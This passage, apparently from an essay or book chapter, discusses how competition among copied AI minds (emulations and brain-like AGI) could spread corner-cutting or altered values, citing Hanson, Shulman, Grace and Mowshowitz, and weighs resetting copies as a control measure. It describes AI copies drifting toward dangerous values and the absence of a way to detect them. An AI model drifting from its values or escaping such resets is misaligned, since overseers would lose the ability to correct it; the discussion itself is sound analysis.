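But competition would not necessarily favour safe values. If firms renewed only the most profitable copies, whatever made those copies profitable would spread, including any willingness to cut corners. This could be another common cause that pushed most copies the same way. Shulman similarly worries that competition could force the owners of emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values.

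In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson argued that human values had already changed enormously since ancient times, and that preventing descendants from choosing their own seemed neither feasible nor fair. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that some core values, such as experiencing happiness, might have changed little, and that AIs, unlike humans, could have any values. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said he would mostly accept a galactic civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks something about how biological humans work has kept their cultures broadly acceptable.

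Brain-like AGI would have a similar anchor only if its built-in drives were good. Good drives would make Hanson's proposal much less risky, because they would keep pulling copies back from cruelty while the copies' tastes and opinions changed. If the drives were bad, frequent resets might preserve a good snapshot's values for a while, but the company would be relying on never missing a reset.

Hanson's view also doesn't require anyone to tolerate a copy that would do very great harm. A company could let its copies develop new manners, loyalties and moral opinions, and reset only those close to becoming dangerous. That would require a reliable way to tell a copy that has changed its views from one that has become dangerous, which nobody has yet.
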